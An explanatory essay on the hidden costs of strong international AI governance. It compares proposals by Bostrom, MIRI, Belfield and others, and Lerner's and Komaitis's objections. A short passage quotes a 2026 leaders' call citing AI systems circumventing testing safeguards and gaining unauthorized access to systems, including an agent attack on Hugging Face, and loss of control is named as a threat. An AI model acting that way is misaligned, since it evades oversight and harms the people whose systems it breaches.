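# The Hidden Costs of Strong International AI Governance and How to Assess Them

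## What strong international AI governance means, and what counts as a hidden cost

AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards and voluntary promises that governments, companies and standards bodies use to steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of it is national, but much of the worry concerns *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a national rule has little effect on a laboratory in another country. This has led to proposals for international control, ranging from a shared scientific panel to a worldwide ban. *Strong international AI governance* means binding international rules on AI, backed by inspections and penalties for violations.

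Supporters of strong international AI governance usually argue that it is needed to prevent catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, makes a "vulnerable world" argument that some future technology may wreck civilisation unless governments get far better at policing. Critics reply that supporters leave out costs such as delayed or lost benefits, people harmed by enforcement, and power concentrated in a few hands. Whether the critics are right depends partly on evidence and partly on what counts as a cost, so the definitions have to come first.

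*Global governance* covers rules and institutions that steer behaviour across borders, and it does not require a world government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as "the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority". Sovereign states run global governance treaties on air traffic and post, and a treaty on AI could work in the same way. Rousseau raised an early form of the critics' complaint in 1756, when he wrote about a plan for a European federation and suspected that founding it might "do more harm in the moment than it would guard against for ages".

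*Governance capacity* is the extent to which institutions can detect activities, make decisions about them and enforce those decisions, whatever the purpose. An agency that could find every large data centre on Earth could use that ability against reckless developers or political opponents.

### Four features of strength

Four features determine how strong an arrangement is. *Scope* is the range of states, companies and activities that the rules cover. For example, a rule might apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a *compute threshold*. *Legal force* is whether the parties are legally bound or have only made a promise. *Verification* is checking that the parties comply, through inspection, monitoring or technical means. *Enforcement* is what happens to a party that does not comply.

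| | Scope | Legal force | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Evidence only; no rules of conduct | None | None | None |
| Testing network | Models that developers submit | Usually voluntary | Tests of the model, seldom of the developer | Lost reputation, perhaps lost customers |
| Inspection agency | Developers and data centres above a threshold | Treaty | Site visits, records, monitoring of chips | Sanctions by member states |
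| Worldwide ban | Everyone, for the banned activity | Treaty plus national criminal law | A search for secret work as well as checks on declared work | Sanctions, seizure, at the limit force |

The milder forms already exist. Stokel-Walker's (2026) *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* reports that the UN has a 40-member scientific panel, which warned in the summer of 2026 that the evidence policymakers need may reach them too late. It also describes a shared testing system that grew out of a standard for benchmarking AI models, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, adopted in March 2025. Most people picture the inspection agency as something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear sites. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that US Representative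 Yassamin Ansari urged Congress in November to "ban artificial superintelligence". A worldwide ban would need every government with enough advanced chips to adopt one and to believe that the others had too.

An arrangement counts as strong only when it combines legal force, verification and enforcement, but its scope can be narrow. A treaty that let inspectors into the dozen companies able to train frontier models would be strong, while a declaration with 190 signatures would not. A single scheme can also combine measures of different strength. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, proposed binding national law where the laboratories are based, agreed capability thresholds that trigger testing before release, compulsory incident reports, a scientific body, and IAEA-type verification for only the most capable systems. The cost of such a scheme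 depends almost entirely on how many systems are subject to that verification.

### The political situation in 2026

No strong regime for AI exists. The closest attempt backed by heads of government is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026 with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

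The call is modest by the four features. It includes verification but no penalties, and as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. It also does not seek a slowdown, according to *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, in which the Romanian outlet DCNews relayed Politico's reporting. In the same article, Stubb said he would personally prefer something like the IAEA. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October. In a commentary that PYMNTS summarised as *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggested that these countries make access to their markets conditional on testing and audits. Denying access would serve as the missing penalty and would not require a treaty.

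The United States, China, Britain and France were absent at the launch. The Greek site Reporter.gr, in *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the countries pushing hardest mostly consume AI and do not host the leading companies. Countries without a frontier laboratory would lose little industry to strict rules, though their citizens would face the same product delays as everyone else.

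President Trump rejected the idea at the UN in the same week. He promised to oppose any "globalist scheme of control", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as The Irish Times reported. At a summit of Pacific-rim economies (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump explained that he did not want to "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026), but he put no figure on that potential.

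The Trump administration's alternative is a voluntary accord with six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), which Trump unveiled at the White House shortly after the UN meetings and called "morally binding". The accord has no legal force but includes some verification, as the companies promised to monitor their models internally, hire outside auditors and set up board oversight. On 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to deadlines of the end of 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls.

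Chinese officials did not sign the September call either, but they do not oppose international oversight. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, asked the Security Council for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date", and that a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel. Fu also attacked "exclusive small circles" of countries in technology. A framework that decides by consensus would let any large power veto penalties, so China could support global governance without supporting strong governance.

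The United States and China have a thin bilateral track on AI. Their officials held a first AI dialogue in September during their regular trade talks. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com printed the two texts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They differ little except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session was set for 27 November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the two governments to use the talks to share good practice for testing advanced models, among other aims.

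Eight days before that date, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026). The agreement is broad, but VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. A day later, Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

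Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, said in July that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the present climate, and nothing that happened in the autumn proved him wrong. The costs of a strong regime therefore cannot be measured yet, only forecast.

### Five kinds of cost

Running and compliance costs are the easiest to see. They include inspectors' salaries and what companies spend to satisfy them. Each signatory of the White House accord has taken on a small version of these costs by promising to pay for a monitoring team and an auditor.

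*Forgone benefits* are good things that a rule delays or prevents. Suppose an agency holds a model back for six months, and medical researchers would have used it to find a drug. The patients who die because of the delay are as real as the victims of an accident, but nobody can identify them, so newspapers won't report their deaths.

Enforcement does harm because an effective penalty has to hurt someone, often bystanders. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. A rule that broad could stop a hospital's research project as easily as a weapons programme. This was one country's export control, not enforcement of a treaty, but an international agency that cut off chips to a state that broke an agreement would do the same kind of damage.

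A rule can also shift risk elsewhere, creating a *risk-risk trade-off* in which reducing one risk raises another. The Indian Express article pointed out that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, beyond the reach of any regime that governs only Western developers. Strict tests would make Western models safer, but they might also send more users to models that nobody has tested, so total risk could still go up.

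The last kind is concentrated power, together with *lock-in*, a situation that is very hard to reverse for a very long time. Even mild forms of governance concentrate a little power. Stokel-Walker remarked that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe, and he reported that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's work on evaluation. A testing standard is fairly easy to ignore, but an agency with the legal power to approve or forbid training runs would be much harder to ignore, and harder to abolish once governments depended on it.

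These categories overlap, and a careless analyst will count one loss twice. If a small laboratory closes because it expects to owe audit fees, the products it would have made are a forgone benefit and the survivors' larger market share is a step towards concentration, but the fees it never paid are not a cost. The categories also differ in how well they can be measured in money. Inspectors bill for their work, but lock-in has no price, which is one reason to expect budgets to omit it.

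### The baseline

A cost is a difference between the world with the institution and the world without it, which is called the *baseline*. Much of the disagreement about AI governance is about the baseline.

Whether a governance regime is worth its cost can depend on how likely an accident would be without it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an inspection regime delays AI applications worth 100 units a year by six months, at a cost of 50 units. Without the regime, an accident costing 10,000 units has a 1% chance of happening that year, and the regime halves that chance. It then saves an expected 50 units (half a percentage point of 10,000) and breaks even. If the chance of an accident without the regime is only 0.1%, the same regime saves an expected 5 units, for a net loss of 45.

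The baseline must therefore include the harms of weak governance. The signatories of the September call cited AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and DCNews reported that the initiators had in mind the attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The baseline must also include concentrated power. The Irish Times wrote that many governments want global rules because they fear that a few companies or a couple of major powers will otherwise control the technology. A fair assessment of an international agency would estimate how much it would add to or reduce that concentration.

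The baseline also includes costs that would arise anyway. If the six companies keep the promises they made at the White House, they will pay auditors whether or not an international agency exists, so only the extra auditing would count as a cost of the agency. But the baseline changes. In September Trump ruled out global control, and by late November he was promising guardrails with Xi. An estimate that assumed either position would last would already be out of date.

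### What "hidden" and "systematically understated" could mean

A *hidden cost* can be omitted, unweighted or unforeseen. An omitted cost is one that a proposal leaves out although other people know about it. For example, the September call proposes mandatory testing before release but doesn't mention that testing takes time. An unweighted cost appears in the text but plays no part in the reasoning. The same call asks governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which concedes that oversight could widen the gap, but it doesn't state how large the effect might be or what the signatories would give up to avoid it. It would be unfair to expect figures in a two-page appeal, but leaving them out of a detailed treaty draft is harder to excuse. An unforeseen cost is one that nobody has thought of yet.

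A reader can find omitted and unweighted costs by going through a proposal line by line. Unforeseen costs don't appear in any document, so the evidence for them has to be indirect, mostly from how often past rules had unexpected costs.

Critics claim that proponents *systematically* understate costs. On one reading, this means that rules tend to cost more than their sponsors predicted. This can be tested by dividing what a rule turned out to cost (the *ex post* estimate) by what its sponsors predicted (the *ex ante* estimate). A ratio above 1 means that they underestimated the cost. A single case proves nothing, because forecasts miss in both directions, so the ratios would have to cluster above 1 across many rules. Even then the test is incomplete, because an ex post study counts only the costs that somebody thought to measure and can miss other damage the rule does.

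Errors in estimating benefits matter too. If forecasters put both costs and benefits at half their true size, the ratio between them is still correct, and so is any decision based on that ratio. Evidence would damage the case for strong governance if it showed that proponents understate costs by a larger proportion than benefits, or that they overstate benefits.

The last reading of "hidden" depends on who overlooked the cost. Opponents of a rule have good reason to look for its costs and some reason to exaggerate them, so their lists are a useful check. If opponents named a cost that proponents left out, the proponents probably omitted it because they were advocating for the rule, and a hostile reviewer would probably have caught it. If neither side foresaw the cost, adding more critics of the same kind would not help much.

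## What the proposals themselves say about their costs

Nick Bostrom's argument for stronger global governance concerns technology in general, with AI as one of several examples. It is still a good first test of the critics' charge because he put a price on part of what he described.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls (useful inventions) and some grey ones (inventions that also do harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main illustration is an imaginary history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

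Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

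Bostrom considers less drastic remedies and finds that none works in general. Censors cannot stop a second scientist from rediscovering a dangerous fact, and nobody can ration a material as common as glass. He guesses that even halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction might lower the risk from individuals by only 5% or 10%. That leaves near-perfect preventive policing within states, together with global governance strong enough to bind the states. He adds that these systems would have to exist beforehand, because the warning time could be hours or days.

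Despite the vivid examples, Bostrom claims only to have found one reason for building such powers, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### What 140 dollars would cover

Bostrom estimates the cost of an imaginary system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious footage to monitoring stations. Officers there work around the clock and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to around US$140 per person per year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

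The figure is conditional ("if the cost falls"), and he doesn't divide it into equipment, data and staff. It is also slightly low as a share of world output. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so the total cost would be roughly $1.08 trillion a year, or about 1.2% of that year's world output of around $88 trillion at market exchange rates. The share falls below 1% only if output is adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, which gives a larger total.

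Labour costs could easily exceed the budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that one officer on duty can monitor 1,000 wearers. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 officers working 40 hours each. At $20,000 per officer, that costs $84 per wearer, or three-fifths of the $140 budget, for about a minute and a half of human attention per wearer each day.

Bostrom also suggests that the system would plausibly save money even if it never prevented a catastrophe, because crime would fall and governments would spend less on police, courts and prisons. He gives no figure for that spending, and the tags would have to save more than a trillion dollars a year to pay for themselves. He adds that greater trust might let beneficial social practices grow. Trust is an indirect and uncertain gain, and at this point in the argument he doesn't weigh it against equally indirect losses, such as dissidents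 who stop speaking.

The $140 covers only one of the five kinds of cost, running costs. It excludes forgone benefits, harm from enforcement, shifted risk and concentrated power.

### The downsides Bostrom lists himself

Bostrom says openly that he will write "almost nothing" about the downsides, partly because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. He still lists quite a few of them.

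Despots could use the new powers to protect themselves from rebellion. People with unpopular beliefs would lose the protection of anonymity, and everyone else might become blandly conventional. A world government would reduce useful competition and diversity between states, and if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might stop for good, because no outside state would remain to show a better way. He also warns that reducing risk through stronger policing at home could raise the risk of war abroad, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens.

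Bostrom's text also contains the numbers needed to estimate harm from enforcement. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is an undeterrable destroyer, which means at least 7,700 people worldwide. He also thinks that after the loss of a few cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Multiplying the two gives 770,000 innocent prisoners. He doesn't do this multiplication, and he discusses mass detention as something governments might try without universal monitoring, so the figure doesn't measure harm from the Panopticon itself. But a rough figure for harm was no harder to produce than the figure for cameras.

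To guard against abuse, he suggests that designers could build the system so that several independent parties must consent before it operates and each official sees only the information needed for the task. He leaves open how likely this is to work in practice. He also argues that a well-meant project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one begun in a crisis.

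Bostrom therefore lists nearly all the costs but doesn't weigh them, leaving that to a fuller evaluation outside the scope of his paper. This becomes a problem when people quote him, because the only cost he puts a number on is probably the least important one.

The historian Michael Bess went further and sketched a federal world government that might exist by 2150. *What Could Go Wrong?* (2022), a chapter on how it could fail, considers that the legislature could become deadlocked, as the UN did during the Cold War, or that one group of nations could take control, which might end in an "Orwellian superstate" or a planetary civil war. Gridlock deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a deadlocked institution still has running costs and enforcement powers but delivers few of the benefits that justified them. The only safeguard mentioned in the publisher's summary of the chapter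 is the vigilance of future generations, although Bess devotes a separate chapter to keeping the system accountable.

### Halting superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has produced one of the most detailed proposals for strong international AI governance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, possibly for decades.

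The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners use them for. The treaty would also ban some research on algorithms. The coalition could use sanctions, visa bans and export controls against states that refused to join or cheated, and it could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

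Scher and colleagues acknowledge five drawbacks in one sentence of their introduction. The agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, create some routes to authoritarianism, give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The loss of the American lead doesn't fit the usual categories, because rivals gain what the United States loses. An analyst adding up costs for the whole world might leave it out, but U.S. policymakers would count it.

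The researchers don't quantify any of these drawbacks, but they say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. If that is right, a halt that removed only a tenth of the risk would save an expected 80 million of the world's 8 billion people, and the cost of inspectors would hardly matter by comparison. Forgone benefits could matter, however, because decades of delayed medicine might also lead to millions of deaths. Lock-in could matter too, because it might last as long as extinction. These two drawbacks most need an estimate because they could change the conclusion.

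The treaty would forbid anyone to train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two models close to the frontier in 2025, which took roughly 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use existing AI, and Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. They chose a low threshold because of the "massive negative effect of setting thresholds too high". Setting one too low would also prevent people from training useful models, but their stated reason leaves this out.

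Two of the same researchers had compared a halt with its alternatives six months earlier. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name four core dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and authoritarian lock-in. They rate four futures on each danger as low, mid or high:

- A global halt rates low on everything except lock-in, where it rates mid.
- A US government race for dominance rates high on lock-in.
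- Continued light regulation rates mid on lock-in.
- A standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects also rates mid.

They also list slower AI benefits as a drawback of the halt.

This is a risk-risk comparison, which few advocates attempt, though the ratings rest on the researchers' own judgement. It also complicates the later claim by Scher and colleagues that their treaty carries less authoritarian risk than the current trajectory, because the earlier ratings give a halt and light regulation the same lock-in risk. The two positions are compatible if light regulation is likely to give way to a government race, and Barnett and Scher do call light regulation untenable. But then the treaty's advantage on lock-in depends on a political forecast, and someone who expects light regulation to last has no reason to accept that advantage.

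### Proposals that let frontier AI continue

Other proposals would regulate the most advanced AI without stopping it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that build on one another. Governments would require risk assessments and audits for the largest training runs, and an international agency would check the national regimes, as the IAEA does for nuclear sites. A chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would deny advanced chips to states without a certified regime. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint public-private project.

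Belfield says compliance would cost a small fraction of what it costs to develop a model, because the rules would apply only above 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the MIRI limit, and only a handful of very rich companies train on that scale. He would also raise the threshold over time so that low-risk projects escape delay, which is sensible. But he gives no percentage for the cost of compliance, and his claim covers only what companies spend on it, not the products delayed while a regulator decides or the research a country loses when it can't import chips. Belfield treats access to chips as an incentive to join, but the same rule would penalize a university in a country whose government refuses.

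Harmonised rules might also save money. The International Chamber of Commerce has warned that differing national standards for AI already raise the cost of doing business, according to *Look to the Skies*, an essay that recommends international aviation rules as a model for AI. A fair estimate of compliance costs would subtract any savings from harmonisation.

The joint project would concentrate power by bringing frontier training together at a few heavily guarded sites, but Belfield expects rising costs to shut out academics and start-ups anyway. That would leave an allied project, giant companies or single states, and he thinks the allied project would be the most legitimate and the least prone to misuse. The argument weakens if training becomes cheap, because the project would then create the concentration that it was supposed to make safer and more legitimate. Belfield acknowledges that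 better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make his scenarios much less attractive.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the lawyers Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit. If they are right, the common objection that strong governance is impossible to check fails. The burden of these checks would still need assessing, since a practicable check can take six months.

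The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, calls for a system centred on the UN. Its opening chapter gives many figures for harm, including a rise in recorded AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. It also cites 11,079 cyber attacks recorded in a year by the EU's cybersecurity agency, though the contributors don't say how many involved AI. They argue that export restrictions haven't stopped AI from spreading, may erode the technological lead of the countries that impose them, and make other countries less willing to cooperate on safety. But they attach no costs to their own framework in that chapter, even though a UN system with real authority would need some penalty of its own.

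A much weaker plan treats costs differently. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest ways for the United States to prepare for a possible slowdown in automated AI research. They say outright that they aren't sure the benefits of slowing down outweigh the downsides, particularly if governments regulate badly. Every recommendation therefore has to meet five conditions:

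- It targets only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It is cheap or clearly useful even if the feared risk never materialises.
- It doesn't put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage.
- It creates no regulator that is likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

### Seven proposals side by side

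The seven proposals in the table range in strength from world government to preparatory steps by one country, and their authors include a philosopher, a historian, policy researchers and an international conference. Fist and colleagues are included for contrast because they don't propose strong international governance. The entries for the four longest documents cover the summaries and opening sections, where authors normally explain what they want and what it would cost. Bess's row is based on the publisher's summary, and the last row on the five conditions and the doubts that introduce them. A dash means the authors don't raise the cost in those passages.

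| | Running and compliance | Forgone benefits | Harm from enforcement | Shifted risk | Power and lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Number: $140 per person a year, if costs fall | Named | Named, partial remedy | Named | Named, remedy |
| Bess | – | – | – | Named (civil war) | Named, remedy is vigilance |
| Scher and colleagues | Named | Named, existing AI stays available | Named (leaked secrets) | – | Named, judged lower than without a treaty |
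| Barnett and Scher | – | Named | – | Rated low, mid or high | Rated mid |
| Belfield | "Small fraction" of development cost, remedy | Named (delay), remedy | Named (privacy), remedy | – | Compared with alternatives |
| World Internet Conference | – | – | Only for other countries' export controls | – | – |
| Fist and colleagues | Named, limit set | Named, limit set | Named (bad regulation) | Named, limit set | Named, limit set |

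The seven proposals are a small sample and were not chosen at random. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions, and governments added more at the UN in September 2026, including a Turkish call for a UN convention and a Singaporean one for a framework convention. Two of the seven come from the same institute and share two authors, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher. Most of the seven are by researchers, who usually list the limitations of their own work, so the sample probably makes the field look more candid than it is. The dashes bias the table in the other direction, because a proposal may discuss a cost in a later chapter or an appendix. The table therefore can't show how common any omission is or why an author left something out.

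The most discussed costs are power and lock-in. Everyone except the World Internet Conference contributors addresses them, although Belfield does so only by comparison with the alternatives. Five of the seven mention forgone benefits. Harm to bystanders is the least discussed. Only Bostrom mentions innocent people whom enforcement would hurt, even though Scher and colleagues and Belfield both rely on sanctions or denying chips.

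Hardly any of the proposals quantify a cost. Bostrom's conditional $140 is the only governance cost given in money, and the ratings by Barnett and Scher are the only other attempt to measure one. The proposals put numbers on the dangers much more readily, such as the 10% chance of extinction or the 7,900 incidents. Bostrom himself puts the cost of the nuclear arms race, his example of what weak global governance allows, at well over $10 trillion. Some of this imbalance is excusable, since nobody knows how to price lock-in. But an author who knows which training runs a rule would stop or delay could at least estimate audit fees and months of waiting. Without such estimates, nobody will later be able to compare predicted costs with actual ones, so the charge that advocates underestimate costs can't yet be tested directly for AI.

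Stronger proposals don't discuss their costs any less than weaker ones do. Bostrom and the MIRI researchers contemplate the most drastic measures and name grave dangers, including permanent tyranny, while the World Internet Conference contributors begin with a milder plan and name no costs for it. Yet Fist and colleagues, with the weakest plan, touch on every kind of cost. The proposals differ more clearly in how their authors treat the costs they name. Bostrom thinks some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting, and Scher and colleagues accept the five drawbacks they name because they think the alternative is worse. Fist and colleagues use costs to decide which measures to reject. This is easier for them because they can drop one recommendation and keep the other 22, whereas a worldwide halt that exempted one large country would fail.

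## Theoretical reasons to expect costs to be understated or overstated

There are theoretical reasons to expect cost estimates for AI governance to err in one direction, even before anyone produces detailed figures. Critics charge that advocates understate the costs, and the law professor Craig Lerner (2018) made this argument in *The Tower of Babel Revisited* before most AI proposals existed. He argues that people who want global answers to existential threats, including asteroids, nuclear war and runaway AI, often "overstate the benefits and understate the costs of collaboration". The title refers to the biblical story in which God stops people from building a tower to heaven by dividing their languages. Lerner thinks the division of humanity into separate nations has advantages that advocates of unity overlook.

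### Lerner's five objections

Lerner doubts that states will agree, because threats described as global affect countries unequally. Russia and Canada might gain farmland from moderate warming, and some countries expect large military or commercial gains from AI. Voluntary codes won't restrain scientists who can earn money and fame from pioneering work. He adds that AI experiments are cheap enough for individuals to run unnoticed, so only monitors with investigative powers could stop them.

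His claim about cheapness doesn't fit frontier AI. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) points out that a small number of companies control much of the computing power, capital and expertise. Inspectors could watch those companies' data centres without searching anyone's home. If better algorithms let small groups train dangerous models, the claim would become true again, and enforcement would cost far more than its planners expected.

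Getting countries to agree is a separate difficulty. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, wrote in Foreign Affairs that China and the United States are unlikely to accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now, though he considers a dedicated international body for AI standards realistic in the short term. A treaty that nobody signs has very low costs. The costs are high when only some countries restrict themselves and they get little safety in return because a major power stays out.

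Lerner worries mainly that a single body assessing threats would fall into groupthink. Members of a group tend to adopt the perceived consensus, and analysts benefit from telling superiors what they want to hear. He notes that few American analysts foresaw the Soviet collapse and that almost none imagined hijackers using airliners as weapons. But these failures happened inside a national government, so they don't show that an international agency would do worse. A better version of his argument is that when many countries assess a threat separately, one country's mistake does less damage.

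A single global rule would also stop countries from trying different policies and learning from the results. Lerner compares countries to American states, which can copy policies that work elsewhere, and he expects more varied policies to produce more data. But experiments are safe only when their failures stay local, and Lerner grants that a country with lax rules on science can endanger others. A treaty could preserve most experimentation by forbidding only a few dangerous activities and letting each country choose how to license and test everything else. A worldwide code for every AI product would prevent much more of it.

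Lerner also values duplicated effort. If ten teams work separately on a problem and each has a 10% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. He thinks the same people would do considerably worse in one large group, but he gives no figure.

The 65% holds only if the teams fail independently. Suppose instead that no team can solve any problem in one half of the set, because all the teams share a wrong assumption, and that each team has a 20% chance of solving any problem in the other half. Each team still succeeds 10% of the time on average, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 45%. Lerner recognises this difficulty and mentions the space shuttle Challenger, whose backup seals were all vulnerable to the same cold weather.

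Having more independent teams raises the chance that at least one succeeds, but it also raises the chance that at least one causes a disaster. If each of ten laboratories has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. Safety research therefore benefits from many independent teams, while training dangerous models becomes riskier with each additional laboratory. A treaty could restrict that training without merging the safety research teams.

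Weak accountability is the most serious of the five objections. Voters can remove a national government, but it is unclear who could remove the heads of a global agency, or who would count as its electorate. Officials who believe they are saving humanity may also ignore dissenters. Lerner thinks accountable national bodies act more decisively, citing NASA's search for dangerous asteroids and the Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project is a poor example, because it was secret and most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding. National governments also aren't accountable to foreigners. A Kenyan harmed by an American AI model, for example, has no vote in the United States. But a treaty could weaken the accountability that people do have. That loss would have no market price, and Lerner asks only that governments weigh it.

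Lerner doesn't measure any of these costs or compare predicted costs with actual ones, and most of his evidence is examples and analogies. He says his points about decentralisation are not meant to settle the issue. His list of costs that advocates might leave out is useful, but he doesn't show that they regularly leave them out.

### A network instead of an overseer

Komaitis offers a way to keep some of the advantages that Lerner fears losing. Responding to the September 2026 call by the Finnish and Norwegian leaders, he considers its demands for testing and independent evaluation essential but thinks the proposed international institution "deserves more thought". He instead proposes a network of national and regional institutes that test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims.

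His model is the internet, which no single body runs. One organisation writes technical standards, regional registries allocate addresses, and another body coordinates domain names. Security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, an American response centre opened, but it didn't become a global authority. Other networks and countries set up their own teams, which have exchanged information since 1990 through a forum called FIRST.

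Komaitis wants AI institutes to use common methods, so that people elsewhere can compare or repeat a test from London or Singapore. He also thinks local evaluators would notice different problems. For example, a researcher in Nairobi might spot a language risk that someone in Silicon Valley misses. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* makes a similar case for institutes as "trusted nodes" in an international network. Part of that network already exists, and Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* traces it to a conference the British government held at Bletchley.

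A network of institutes would reduce the risk of groupthink and wouldn't give one agency control over everyone. But a company might have to pay for similar tests in 20 countries unless the institutes accept one another's results. If the institutes all use the same benchmark to avoid this duplication, they may all miss the same danger, as in the example of teams that share a wrong assumption.

The internet comparison is weakest on enforcement. Security teams usually gain by warning one another, whereas AI companies and rival governments often gain by keeping secrets. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is much more concentrated than the internet. He wants institutes to have controlled access to models, but access alone wouldn't stop a company that ignored their findings. The network would have lower costs than a strong regime partly because it would do less. The two could be combined, with national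 institutes carrying out the inspections a treaty requires.

### Why early estimates may be too low

The simplest reason to expect costs to be understated is *optimism bias*, the tendency to underestimate how long a plan will take and how much it will cost. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a common form of it the "planning fallacy", in which people imagine the steps of their own plan and pay too little attention to how similar plans turned out. Kahneman saw this in a team he led to write a school curriculum. The work took eight years. The team had expected to finish in about two, although one member knew that comparable teams had taken at least seven years or given up.

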